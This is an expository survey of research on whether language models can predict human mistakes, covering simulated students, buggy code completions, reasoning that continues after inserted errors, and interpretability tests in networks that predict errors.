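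Recognising an author also improves predictions less than one might expect. Tang and colleagues applied the Maia4All method to Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, and to 30 authors with little published text. With 2,000 tokens from each author, matching them to prolific authors lowered the loss by about 0.025 bits per token compared with adjusting the original model directly. Matching helped with 22 of the 30 authors. Both versions had learned from the same 2,000 tokens, so the full value of knowing the author is probably larger than this difference.

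Those figures concern style, which affects nearly every sentence. Error habits show only where the writer has a chance to make the error, so a page about the French Revolution contains no evidence about how its author subtracts. A pupil who never carries reveals it in the first sum that needs a carry. A careful pupil who forgets to carry in 5% of such sums will complete a page of twenty without an error 36% of the time, so a clean page provides only 1.5 bits of evidence that the pupil never forgets.

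A heading such as "Year 3 homework" can narrow down the likely errors, as a rating does in chess, but it reveals nothing about the individual. A famous name may help predict that person's own mistakes if the training text included enough of their work. Without such clues, a model gets the lowest loss by predicting a mixture of what everyone who might have written the page would write. This gives common mistakes a substantial probability and mistakes particular to one writer very little.

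## Language models asked to answer as a mistaken student

A base model that continues a pupil's exercise book has to infer the pupil's habits from the page. People who want simulated students usually instead ask a chat model, which can often solve the problem itself, for the wrong answer a student would give. Trainee teachers can practise on such a model, and test writers can use its answers as the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Because the model usually has the correct answer, its results indicate how much having that answer helps it predict a student's mistake.

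### What a chat model's failure means

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *HACHIMI-II* that a chat model, whose later training rewards correct and helpful answers, fills the gaps in a student's knowledge with its own. They call this competence leakage. The model either solves the problem despite its role or makes an error at a step the student would get right.

Suppose a page of sums shows that a pupil always takes the smaller digit from the larger, and the next sum is 62 − 38. If a base model gives a low probability to 36, the answer this method produces, it has failed to predict the pupil. If a chat model writes the correct answer, 24, it may have had no information that pointed to 36, or its later training may have favoured the correct answer anyway. A chat model that reproduces students' errors is therefore good evidence that language models can predict them, but a chat model's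 failure to do so is weak evidence about the limits of next-token prediction.

Any believable mistake satisfies someone who asks a model to play a weak student, so the task is closer to inventing a student's work than to predicting it. It tests prediction only when researchers compare the model's answer with a student's recorded answer.

### MISTAKE

*Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) presents MISTAKE, a training method that works without a dataset of real student errors. A language model generates the errors, and a consistency check gives more weight to the better ones.

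In one example, the task is to find the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10. The range is the largest number minus the smallest, so the correct answer is 17 − (−10) = 27. Given the question and the correct answer, the model generates three wrong answers, such as 2, 12 and 17. A second copy of the model then describes a misconception that would explain each one. For 17, the description might be that the student believes the range is the largest number in the list. A third copy receives the question and this description and predicts the student's answer. If that prediction is also 17, the example counts double in later training.

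For the wrong answer 2, the second copy might produce only the explanation that the student does not subtract the smallest number from the largest, which is too vague to recover 2 from. The third copy might then subtract the last number from the first and get 12. The example still counts once, because 12 is also wrong. If the third copy had answered 27, the correct answer, the example would have been excluded.

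Ross and Andreas used these examples to fine-tune two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. One copy learned to answer as a student with a given misconception, and the other learned to name the misconception behind a given answer. They did four rounds of fine-tuning, generating new examples each time, and tested the models on multiple-choice questions from Eedi, an online mathematics platform. Expert teachers had written the wrong options and described the misconceptions behind many of them.

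In the first test, the model receives a question, four options and a description of a misconception, and must pick the option the misconception leads to. In another, it invents wrong answers, and the score is the share that match an expert's wrong option. The table compares models that had no MISTAKE training. The last column includes only the invented answers that passed the consistency check.

| Model | Questions solved correctly | Picks the mistaken student's answer | Invented answers that match an expert's | The same, after the check |
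|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 69.4% | 40.8% | 22.6% | 37.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.1% | 40.6% | 32.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 64.1% | 42.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.4% | 66.3% | 44.7% | 49.0% |

MISTAKE training raised Llama's score on the first test from 40.8% to 44.4%. Versions of the method without any check were among the worst. The gains in the last column are larger, but they exclude the good wrong answers that the check rejected.

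Every model was much better at solving the questions than at answering them as a mistaken student, even when told what the student's misconception was. A random guess at the student's answer among four options is right 25% of the time, and ruling out the correct answer raises that to 33%. Llama and GPT-3.5 scored only 7 or 8 percentage points above 33%. GPT-4.1 did far better, but it is a 2025 model, so its score doesn't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

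A model can predict the mistaken answer to some items without knowing the correct one. One item asks how many millilitres there are in 3 litres (the correct answer is 3000), and the misconception is that a litre contains 100 millilitres. The trained model multiplied 3 by 100 and chose 300, which matches the key.

Another item asks for a common multiple of 4, 6 and 12, with the options 2, 12, 18 and 20. The student is described as picking a multiple of one of the numbers that is not a common multiple of all three. The model chose 12, which is the correct answer, so this student would not pick it. A predictor must be able to check common multiples to rule out 12. Both 18, a multiple of 6, and 20, a multiple of 4, still fit the description. The key gives 20 as the student's answer, and neither the correct answer nor the description explains why it is 20 rather than 18.

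Ross and Andreas also tested the reverse problem, in which the model sees a wrong answer and must describe the misconception behind it. They ranked the 2,587 misconceptions in the Eedi collection by their similarity to the model's description. The score is one divided by the true misconception's rank, or zero if it ranks below 25th. Training raised Llama's score from 0.178 to 0.204. GPT-4.1 scored 0.271, roughly what it would get if the true misconception always ranked fourth.

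In one of these items, a student answered 50.99 to 50.09 − 0.1. The trained model suggested that the student had added instead of subtracting, but that would give 50.19. The expert attributed the answer to Borrow-No-Decrement, the bug of borrowing without reducing the next digit. This faulty rule is easy to carry out, but the model did not identify it from one answer.

### Giving the model the correct answer

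*Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?* (2026) is the most direct test of the answer key's value. Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 for three wrong options to each of 429 Eedi questions. When the models answered without reasoning first, DeepSeek-V3.2 suggested 34% of the experts' wrong options and GLM-4.7 suggested 42%. When they reasoned first, both reached 52%.

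The researchers then examined 240 records of this reasoning. The models typically solved the problem correctly, then described a possible misconception and followed it to a wrong answer, although the prompt did not suggest this order. In one record, the model simplifies (6 + 9m)/3 to 2 + 3m. It then considers a student who divides only the 6 and gets 2 + 9m, and another who adds 6 and 9m to make 15m, then divides to get 5m.

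The models failed mostly because they got the correct solution wrong or chose badly among the candidates. They generally carried out a faulty procedure reliably once they had described it. Putting the correct solution in the prompt improved the match with the experts' options by 8%.

This supports the stronger claim, but the task favours it in two ways. First, a model needs the correct answer just to avoid suggesting it as a wrong option. Without reasoning, DeepSeek made this mistake 0.39 times per question, and with reasoning only 0.02 times. Second, test writers are advised to start from the correct solution and apply a common error to one of its steps, so a model that works the same way is likely to produce the same options. But a pupil who has never learned the correct method cannot start from it. The study did not use counts of pupils' choices, so it shows only that the correct answer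 helps a model predict what experts think pupils will do.

### How many pupils err and which error they make

In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 631 multiple-choice questions from a national mathematics test that American pupils take in grades 4, 8 and 12, along with statistics on how pupils had answered. They then had ten open models role-play classes of up to 300 pupils at four levels of ability.

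The share of simulated pupils who got a question right was correlated with the share of real pupils who did. In grade 12, the correlation was 0.78 for the best single model, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. Combining three models raised it to 0.82.

The simulated pupils were much worse at choosing the same wrong answers as real pupils. Depending on the model, their most popular wrong option matched the real pupils' on about 31 to 47% of questions. On a question with four options, a random choice among the three wrong ones would match 33% of the time, so the weakest results are no better than chance. Acquaye and colleagues call the results modestly above chance, but they put chance at 25%, which counts the correct option as a possible choice.

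In the formula for the best forecast, e is the chance of an error and q is the way errors divide among the wrong answers. These models gave useful information about e but little about q. Even their information about e was incomplete, because a model can rank questions well by difficulty, as a correlation shows, and can still simulate a class that is far too strong or too weak overall.

The study also found that models weaker at mathematics often simulated students better. Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, solved 74% of the questions itself and produced the correlation of 0.78. Qwen2.5, with 32 billion parameters, solved 93% but reached only 0.51 in the same grade. Acquaye and colleagues suggest that models that get more of the problems wrong may better reproduce what struggling students find hard.

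The pattern has exceptions. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, solved 81% of the questions and had a correlation of 0.44. A newer Gemma model solved 83%, but its correlation stayed above 0.70 in every grade. Models from one family share much of their training, so part of the difference may come from how each company trained its models to play roles.

Other researchers have reported similar trouble with strong solvers. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) finds that larger models' estimates of which questions are hard tend to match one another but diverge from students' experience. It attributes this partly to the models' inability to suppress what they know. However, its simulations used only instructions, with no examples of students' errors. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) points to a limit of weak models. A model that can barely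 do the task will make many errors, but they may be unrelated to what people find difficult.

Ross and Andreas found instead that models better at solving problems were generally better at giving the mistaken student's answer. Their prompts specified which misconception to follow and instructed the model not to answer correctly. Acquaye and colleagues gave their models only a student's grade and ability level, so each model also had to predict whether that student would answer incorrectly. Greater problem-solving ability seems to help a chat model work out a specified error, but hurt when the model must answer incorrectly without being told to.

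### Whether the simulated student keeps the mistake

A student with a stable misconception should not drop it just because someone says "wrong". *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) used this idea to test seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. Each model played a student who had given a particular wrong answer and then received a teacher's comment. The prompt did not name the misconception.

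In one of their examples, the student has used the smaller-from-larger rule and answered 63 to 182 − 125. A targeted comment would deal with the swapped digits. A misaligned comment deals with a different misconception from the same area of mathematics, and a generic comment says only that the answer is wrong. Do and colleagues recorded how often the simulated student changed to the correct answer, here 57, after each kind of comment. They combined the three rates into a selective flip score:

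score = rate after targeted comments − ½ × (rate after misaligned comments + rate after generic comments)

A student who changed only after targeted comments would score 1, and one who always changed would score 0. The table gives results for four of the models on arithmetic problems built from known faulty rules.

| Model | Corrected after targeted comment | After misaligned comment | After generic comment | Score |
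|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The models corrected themselves almost regardless of what the teacher said. Asking them to consider whether the comment was relevant raised no model's score above 0.14. In another version, the models first had to explain the wrong answer. Several of the stronger ones gave coherent explanations that fitted the misconception, but abandoned it at the teacher's next comment.

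Do and colleagues also report that more capable models scored lower. They measured capability by how often a model reached the correct answer after a generic comment. The scoring formula subtracts that same rate, so part of the relation follows from how the score is calculated.

Training quickly changed this behaviour. Do and colleagues used about 7,000 examples based on the arithmetic problems and about 6,000 based on Eedi questions, all written by GPT-4o-mini. In these examples, a student gives way to targeted comments and resists or hesitates after the others. Fine-tuning on examples based on the same kind of problem raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's score by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and 0.250 on Eedi questions, and the smaller Llama's by 0.447 and 0.090. Models trained on one kind of problem also improved substantially on the other. A small model can therefore learn to keep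 a wrong answer, which suggests that the original failure came largely from how developers had trained these models to respond.

No real pupils took part, however, and the researchers decided what a faithful student would do. Their standard suits a child with a stable bug, but much less so a careful pupil who forgot a carry, because that pupil may well find the slip when told only that the answer is wrong. Some of the children VanLehn studied even switched bugs partway through a test without any comment from a teacher.

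### Predicting the student instead of playing one

To address competence leakage, Jiang and colleagues' system, HACHIMI-II, asks the model to predict what the student will do next instead of playing the student.

The system first has the model describe the student in the third person, based on earlier answers or the conversation so far. It adds a matching profile from a collection of invented students, which supplies guesses about traits such as confidence and motivation. The model then predicts how the student will handle the current question, including whether the student will make an error, at which step, and why. Fixed rules turn this prediction into instructions, such as to make one error at a certain step and answer in a single sentence. The model writes an answer, and the system has it try again if the answer doesn't follow them.

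In one real tutoring session, a tutor asked a student to multiply out 3(n − 4). The student multiplied only the n and wrote 3n − 4. Four role-playing versions of the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model all wrote the correct answer, 3n − 12. HACHIMI-II predicted the student's error and wrote 3n − 4.

The role-playing versions gave weak and strong students similar scores. On the science section of Brazil's national secondary-school exam, the weakest third of students got 22% of the questions right. The role-playing versions gave these students simulated scores of 78 to 83%, while HACHIMI-II gave them 15%. HACHIMI-II also ranked individual students fairly well, with rank correlations of about 0.7 between simulated and real scores on this exam and two sets of mathematics questions.

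HACHIMI-II was less accurate at predicting which questions a student would miss. On Chinese third-grade mathematics, its predictions matched the student's result 75% of the time, compared with 53% for the best role-playing version. But these students were right 83% of the time, so always predicting a correct answer would have matched more often than either. On the Brazilian exam, always predicting a wrong answer would have matched 61% of the time, compared with 63% for HACHIMI-II.

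For tutoring conversations, another model labelled each error by the kind of knowledge involved, the stage of the solution and the cause. On conversations from Eedi, HACHIMI-II matched 31.5% of students' errors on all three labels, compared with 17.2% for the best role-playing version. On conversations from Khan Academy, an American education non-profit, the figures were 56.5% and 11.0%.

Much of this improvement came from making more errors. HACHIMI-II was much better than role-play at predicting when a student would err, but its errors were no more likely to match the student's. The published scores imply that about 37% of its errors matched in the Eedi conversations, compared with 36% for the best role-playing version. In the Khan Academy conversations, the shares were about 25% and 36%.

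Jiang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Without the forecast of how the student would handle each question, the average simulated score on the Brazilian exam rose from 38% to 80%, while the real average was 39%. This version still described the student in the third person, so that description alone was not enough to keep the simulated score close to the real one. The model also had to make a forecast before it wrote the answer.

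Asking directly can also fail. When Acquaye and colleagues asked models what percentage of pupils would solve a question, the answers barely correlated with the real figures, and role-play did far better. Their models had no information about any actual pupil, whereas HACHIMI-II bases its forecast on a student's record.

According to Jiang and colleagues, a model must know the correct solution to judge where a student will depart from it. This is nearly identical to the stronger claim, but their experiments don't test it, because every version used the same model and so could solve the problems equally well. Their examples count against it. A predictor can get from 3(n − 4) to 3n − 4 by multiplying the first term and copying the second. In another example, a student walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. HACHIMI-II predicted that the student would average the two speeds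 and answer 12.5. That takes one addition and one division, while the correct answer, 12, requires the total distance and the total time. The prediction can't be checked, because the records show only that the student was wrong. Knowing the solution may still help a model judge that a student is likely to get a problem wrong.

### Training on real students' mistakes

In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared instructing models with training them on real students' messages. Each model had to write the pupil's next message in Eedi's conversations between human tutors and middle-school pupils. They fine-tuned two small Llama models on the pupils' messages in 1,147 conversations, using next-token prediction with the same log loss used to train base models. They tested all the models on 382 other conversations.

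When a real pupil's message contained an error, a language model checked whether the simulated pupil's message contained the same error. The middle column shows how often the real and simulated pupils were both right or both wrong, across all messages that answered a tutor's question.

| Model | Right or wrong as the pupil was | Same error as the pupil |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple instructions | 59.3% | 2.2% |
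| GPT-5 mini, reasoning first | 58.7% | 0.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 56.7% | 6.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 55.6% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of the whole conversation | 67.6% | 18.7% |

The smallest model in the table reproduced pupils' errors almost four times as often as GPT-4.1 with simple instructions. GPT-5 mini did worst, although it had time to reason and was told how the researchers would score it. The chat models led slightly in the middle column, mostly because they answered correctly, as pupils usually did. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, likewise found that a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters followed flawed reasoning more faithfully than much larger chat models.

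Fine-tuning also made the simulated pupils more realistic in other ways. Their share of correct answers was closer to that of real pupils, and they wrote short messages, though these became too short. After a further round of training, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 2.3 words per message, compared with 4.1 for the pupils. Scarlatos and colleagues then rewarded the models for matching pupils on all the study's measures at once. This slightly reduced the share of pupils' errors that the models reproduced, perhaps because the models had produced too few matching errors to learn from.

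Even a perfect forecast might not score much higher than the 8% match. As with blunders in chess, a model that always writes the most likely answer will miss any error that most pupils avoid. A model that samples its answers from a perfect forecast will reproduce an error with a 15% probability for only 15% of the pupils who make it. The probability each model gave to the pupil's actual words would be a fairer measure. Scarlatos and colleagues also say that nobody knows the highest possible score on their measures.

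The last row of the table shows how much information about the pupil can add. GPT-4.1 was given a summary of the pupil drawn from the full conversation, including the part it was supposed to predict, so the summary could reveal the errors themselves. With the summary, GPT-4.1 matched 18.7% of the errors, more than eight times its score without it, although its ability to solve the problems was the same in both cases.

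A fair test would not give the predictor that summary, but a pupil's earlier work could supply some of the same information. The Eedi data did not include earlier work, so the fine-tuned models had no record of the pupil from before each conversation. They learned how pupils in general write and how often they make mistakes, and the messages they generated varied little from one pupil to the next.

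## Code and proofs that go wrong partway

A mistake partway through a proof or program changes what the writer puts on the lines after it, whereas a wrong answer to a sum usually ends the text. For example, a student who sets up the wrong equation may solve it perfectly, so the later lines all follow from that equation but don't answer the question.

To predict such a text well, a model has to predict the faulty line, detect it once it appears, and then continue as the writer would. The writer usually hasn't noticed the fault, so predicting a continuation that builds on it usually gives a lower log loss. Because the loss adds up over the whole text, an unexpected mistake raises it once if the model adapts, and repeatedly if the model keeps predicting a correct solution.

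### A student who proves the converse

Suppose a teacher asks for a proof that, for any whole number n, if n² is even, then n is even. The usual proof starts with an odd n, so n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Then n² = 4k² + 4k + 1, which is odd. Since every odd number has an odd square, n must be even if n² is even.

A common mistake is to prove the converse, that even numbers have even squares, which is true but isn't what the teacher asked for. The table shows a student making this mistake, with invented probabilities for three predictors. In this student's class, 70% of students start the proof from an odd n, 20% from an even n and 10% in some other way.

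| What the student writes | Predictor that has learned only valid proofs | Predictor that has learned the fault and can do the algebra | Predictor that has learned the fault but can't do the algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose n is even, so n = 2k. | 1% (6.6 bits) | 20% (2.3 bits) | 20% (2.3 bits) |
| Then n² = 4k². | 95% (0.1 bits) | 95% (0.1 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
| This is 2(2k²), so n² is even. | 95% (0.1 bits) | 95% (0.1 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
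| Therefore, if n² is even, n is even. | 5% (4.3 bits) | 80% (0.3 bits) | 80% (0.3 bits) |
| Total loss | 11.1 bits | 2.8 bits | 6.6 bits |

Almost all the loss of the predictor that has learned only valid proofs comes from the first and last lines. At the last line, it predicts that the student will either go on to the case of an odd n, which would complete a valid proof, or claim only that even numbers have even squares. The predictor that has learned the fault loses 8.3 bits less on this student. It loses about 0.3 bits more on each student who starts from an odd n, if it gives that start 70% and the first predictor gives it 89%. Averaged over the class, the loss on the opening line still falls from 1.78 to 1.16 bits.

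Predicting the middle lines of the proof requires correct algebra. A student who confuses a statement with its converse can still square 2k correctly. A predictor that took the opening mistake as a sign of general incompetence might expect 2k² and assign too little probability to the correct 4k². Knowing the valid proof doesn't help with these lines, because it starts from an odd n and contains different algebra. The predictor must reason correctly from the student's own starting point, which is a broader skill than knowing the right answer to this question.

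### Codex and buggy prompts

The best-known evidence that a language model continues faulty work with more faulty work comes from programming. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code, and tested it on 158 short problems. Each problem had a written description, a reference solution and tests that a correct program must pass.

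For 30 of the problems, the researchers also wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a single mistyped character or an off-by-one count. In one condition, Codex saw three correct solved examples before each new problem. In another, it saw three subtly buggy ones, and in a further condition it saw none. The examples never included the problem Codex had to solve.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Telling it to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. The same model did better after correct examples, so its buggy output understated its ability. Chen and colleagues doubt that the bugs merely confused Codex, because its training data contained plenty of code with similar faults.

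*Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains the result as imitation. In the training data, bugs are more common after buggy code than after clean code, so a model predicts the data better if it assigns bugs a higher probability there. Larger models wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples, but the gap between their performance after clean examples and after buggy ones was wider than for smaller models.

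The examples solved other problems, so no particular error could carry over into the new program. They were only evidence about the writer, much like the random moves that made Karvonen's chess model play worse. Chen and colleagues found that Codex erred more often, but they did not compare its bugs with any programmer's, so they did not test whether it could predict which errors a programmer would make.

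In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put the bug into the program that the model had to finish. In one problem, the function must go through a list of deposits and withdrawals and report whether the balance ever falls below zero. The correct code adds each amount to the balance. The altered code subtracts it, so deposits of 1 and 2 take the balance to −3.

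A programmer who had typed the minus sign by accident would go on to write the usual check for a balance below zero, and the program would fail. But if the programmer had noticed the sign and could not change it, they would check for a balance above zero, and the program would work. Dinh and colleagues call these bugs "potential" because whether a program is right depends on how someone finishes it. Similarly, the student could still have fixed the converse proof by adding the case of an odd n before the last line.

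The 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model passed the tests 54.9% of the time when it continued correct code, but only 3.1% of the time when one operator in that code had been reversed. When given no partial code, it passed 9.3% of the time. The pass rate also fell, from 37.8% to 4.3%, with real bugs, which Dinh and colleagues took from programs that people had submitted to contest websites and later corrected.

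These pass rates show how strongly an error affects what follows, but they can't distinguish a confused model from one that accurately predicts a programmer who hasn't noticed the error, because both fail the tests. The rejected contest programs include the second half that each person went on to write. Dinh and colleagues could have tested prediction by comparing the model's continuation with that second half, but they used only the tests.

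They also used a model's token probabilities to locate likely errors. They looked for the line where the actual token was least probable compared with the model's most probable token, had another model rewrite that line, and then let CodeGen finish the program. This raised CodeGen's pass rate on the reversed operators from 3.1% to 24.9%.

### Predicting the buggy line itself

Researchers were looking for bugs in improbable code before today's language models existed. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) studied 8,296 bug fixes in ten Java projects, using simple models that predict each token from the few before it and from patterns in nearby code. Buggy lines were less probable than other lines, and the fixes were more probable than the bugs they replaced. Inspecting the least probable lines first found bugs about as efficiently as two standard bug-finding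 tools. A model that could predict programmers' bugs would be worse at this job, because it would assign those bugs a higher probability.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, came close to testing that kind of foresight. They took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of faults in Java projects. For each bug, they gave each model the code before the buggy line and asked it to continue, then compared the line each model wrote with the programmer's buggy line and the later fix. They repeated the test on ConDefects, a collection of faults from October 2021 to September 2023.

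| Model | Collection | Exactly the programmer's buggy line | Exactly the later fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Defects4J | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4 | Defects4J | 10.8% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Defects4J | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| StarCoder2, 15 billion parameters | Defects4J | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | ConDefects | 6.2% | 11.2% |

When GPT-4 reproduces a programmer's bug, it has correctly predicted what the programmer wrote, although Guo and colleagues count this as a failure. GPT-4 predicted 10.8% of the faulty lines exactly, about a third of its 29.9% rate on ordinary lines from the same projects.

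Memory accounts for an unknown share of these successes. Defects4J is old and widely used, and its bugs and fixes may both have been in GPT-4o's training data. GPT-4o's exact matches with the bug fell from 27.8% on Defects4J to 6.2% on the newer faults. The two collections differ in other ways, so memory may not explain the whole drop, but 6.2% is the safer estimate of how often GPT-4o could predict an unfamiliar bug word for word.

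The collections also contain only places where a programmer made a mistake, so a ratio of about one to one between bugs and fixes isn't evidence that models predict programmers will err half the time. As with blunders in chess, even an ideal predictor's first choice would miss any bug that most programmers avoid.

Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) examined memorization more directly in *Model See, Model Do?*. They used 16,899 small Java bugs, each confined to one statement, and models whose training data is largely public. They checked whether the training data contained each bug and its fix. It contained neither in 67% of cases, only the fix in 14%, only the bug in 7% and both in 13%.

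Each model then continued the preceding code five times. In every group, the continuations matched the bug much more often than the fix. This tendency was strongest when the model had seen only the bug and weakest when it had seen neither the bug nor the fix. So the models can produce some programmers' bugs without having memorised the exact text, although they may have seen close variants. The 3-, 7- and 15-billion-parameter versions of StarCoder2 barely differed.

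When Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared average loss per token instead, the result partly reversed. For pairs that StarCoder2's 7-billion-parameter version had not seen, the fix had the lower average loss 57% of the time. They attribute the conflict to how a model chooses tokens when it writes. Length may also contribute, because fixes tend to be longer. For example, a bug of ten tokens at 0.55 bits each has a total loss of 5.5 bits and a probability of 2.2%. A fix of twelve tokens at 0.5 bits each has a lower average loss, but its total loss is 6 bits and its probability is 1.6%.

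### Continuing from an inserted error

Researchers often study what happens after a mistake by inserting one themselves. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model had solved correctly step by step. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Another language model then sorted the results.

| Type of problem | Solved without interference | Ignored the error | Openly corrected it | Ended with a wrong answer |
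|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model followed the false step more often on problems it found harder, and the type of error mattered much less. Altered numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time on multistep arithmetic, one of the hard tasks, but only 3.9% of the time on the word problems. Two people who checked a sample of the labels found that the sorting model had counted too many open corrections, but they agreed with it on 96% of the sample about which continuations had carried the error to a wrong answer.

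On an easy problem, then, this model mostly reaches the right answer regardless of what is already written. This is useful in an assistant, but it makes the model a poor predictor of what a pupil will write after an unnoticed slip.

*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) shows the same conflict across 13 models. In one of its word problems, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives away half. The researchers changed the partial solution to read 42 + 14 = 54, when the sum is 56. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27, which counts as a failure because the correct answer is 28. A pupil who had written 54 would very probably answer 27 too. Reaching 27 requires correct division, just as the converse proof requires correct algebra.

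Accuracy after such errors fell from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, and from 98% to 73% for GPT-4o-mini. Stronger models mostly recovered. GPT 5.2 went from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 98% to 99%, a difference of one problem in a hundred. In another problem, the altered line was 40 − 7 = 89, and Gemini 3 Flash called the 89 a typo and replaced it with 33. Few pupils would write 89 there, so some of the inserted errors are also easier to spot than real ones.

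A model's tendency to recover from errors depends on its training as well as its size. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that inserted errors lowered success by 78.1% on average in models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and by 41.7% in larger ones. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, recovered much better. However, *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a small change that made the first step wrong substantially lowered the final accuracy of reasoning models.

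### Detecting an error and building on it anyway

A model that carries an error forward may have failed to detect it, or may have been able to detect it and continued anyway. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these cases by showing models the same error either in the user's message or at the start of their own answer. When the error was "The answer is 3" after a question about 1 + 1, one model corrected the user at length but let the statement stand in its own answer.

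Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error),

so that 0 means the model recovers equally well in both cases and 1 means it recovers only from the user's error. The average for 14 open models without special reasoning training was 0.645. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. The models could therefore correct many of these errors but continued as if nothing were wrong.

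Tsui's proposed explanation is consistent with the idea that models learn to predict their training text. In most of the ordinary training conversations he examined, the answers contained no words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". People tend to remove their false starts before sharing their work, so a model trained on finished answers gets few examples of a mistake followed by its correction. Training on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

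Tests with inserted errors may overstate how well the models could detect mistakes. When Tsui showed models their own mistakes as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8%. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to fix artificial mistakes and found that this training transferred poorly to mistakes the models made themselves. The models often repeated their own errors even after flagging them.

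Other experiments also found that models judge flawed text better than they continue it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), reasoning models were good at recognising irrelevant thoughts but recovered poorly when researchers inserted such thoughts into their reasoning. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) reports that five code models usually recognised that a faulty instruction was wrong when asked about it, but made more errors when they wrote code under it. Carrying a mistake forward is therefore weak evidence that a model could not have detected it.

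### Flawed proofs

Research on flawed proofs has focused on detecting errors. In *FaithSieve* (2026), a system receives a problem and a complete proof, written by a language model and divided into numbered steps. The system must either judge the proof correct or give the number of the first erroneous step, defined as the earliest one that makes the proof unreliable.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, found that the leading models of the time struggled to locate the first wrong step in students' solutions to mathematics problems, even when given a reference solution. The models did better when they first wrote a corrected version that stayed close to the student's own approach. A reference solution may take a different route from the student's, so a difference between the two isn't necessarily a mistake. These results are more than a year old, and newer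 models may well do better.

Forecasting a mistake differs from marking one because the forecaster sees only the lines before it. In the converse proof, a marker can wait for the last line, where the student claims something that doesn't follow from the algebra, but a forecaster has to give a good probability to "Suppose n is even" after seeing only the question. Some systems may be good at one task and poor at the other, since even a perfect marker need not know which mistakes are common.

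Neither *FaithSieve* nor the work of Srivatsa and colleagues tests forecasting. The experiments with inserted errors can't test it, because no person wrote the errors or the lines that would have followed. A direct test would take students' flawed proofs, cut each one off just before the mistake, and measure the probability a model gives to the student's next line and the lines after it. The closest evidence is still the work of Guo and colleagues and Al-Kaswan and colleagues on single lines of code.

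AI systems can now prove research-level theorems, so they can easily produce a valid argument to replace most flawed student proofs. But to predict a particular student's mistake, a model must also work out, for example, whether the student will start by assuming that n is even, and a valid proof contains no information about that.

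## What the predictors compute inside

A model that can write a valid proof may not work one out when it predicts a flawed proof. Its output can't show whether it does, so researchers have looked inside networks that predict mistakes, mostly in chess.

### Two routes to a wrong answer

Under Christiano's distinction, a network could predict the pupil's answer of 75 for 47 + 38 in two ways. "Compute then adjust" here means that the network works out 85 first, and "compute less" means that it never represents 85. In chess, a network that receives a low rating might find the best move and then lower that move's probability because weak players often miss it. Alternatively, the calculations that would find the move might contribute very little at that rating.

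These networks run every layer for every prediction, so "computing less" doesn't save any time. It means only that some layers contribute less to finding the good answer.

Both routes start with 7 + 8 = 15 and write down the 5, so finding a 15 inside the network wouldn't distinguish them, but finding 85 would. Three tests should give different results depending on which route the network uses.

| Test when the writer is weak | Compute then adjust | Compute less |
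|---|---|---|
| Look for the good answer in the network's activity | It is there in some layer | It is in no layer |
| Compare earlier layers with later ones | The good answer appears, then loses influence | The good answer never appears |
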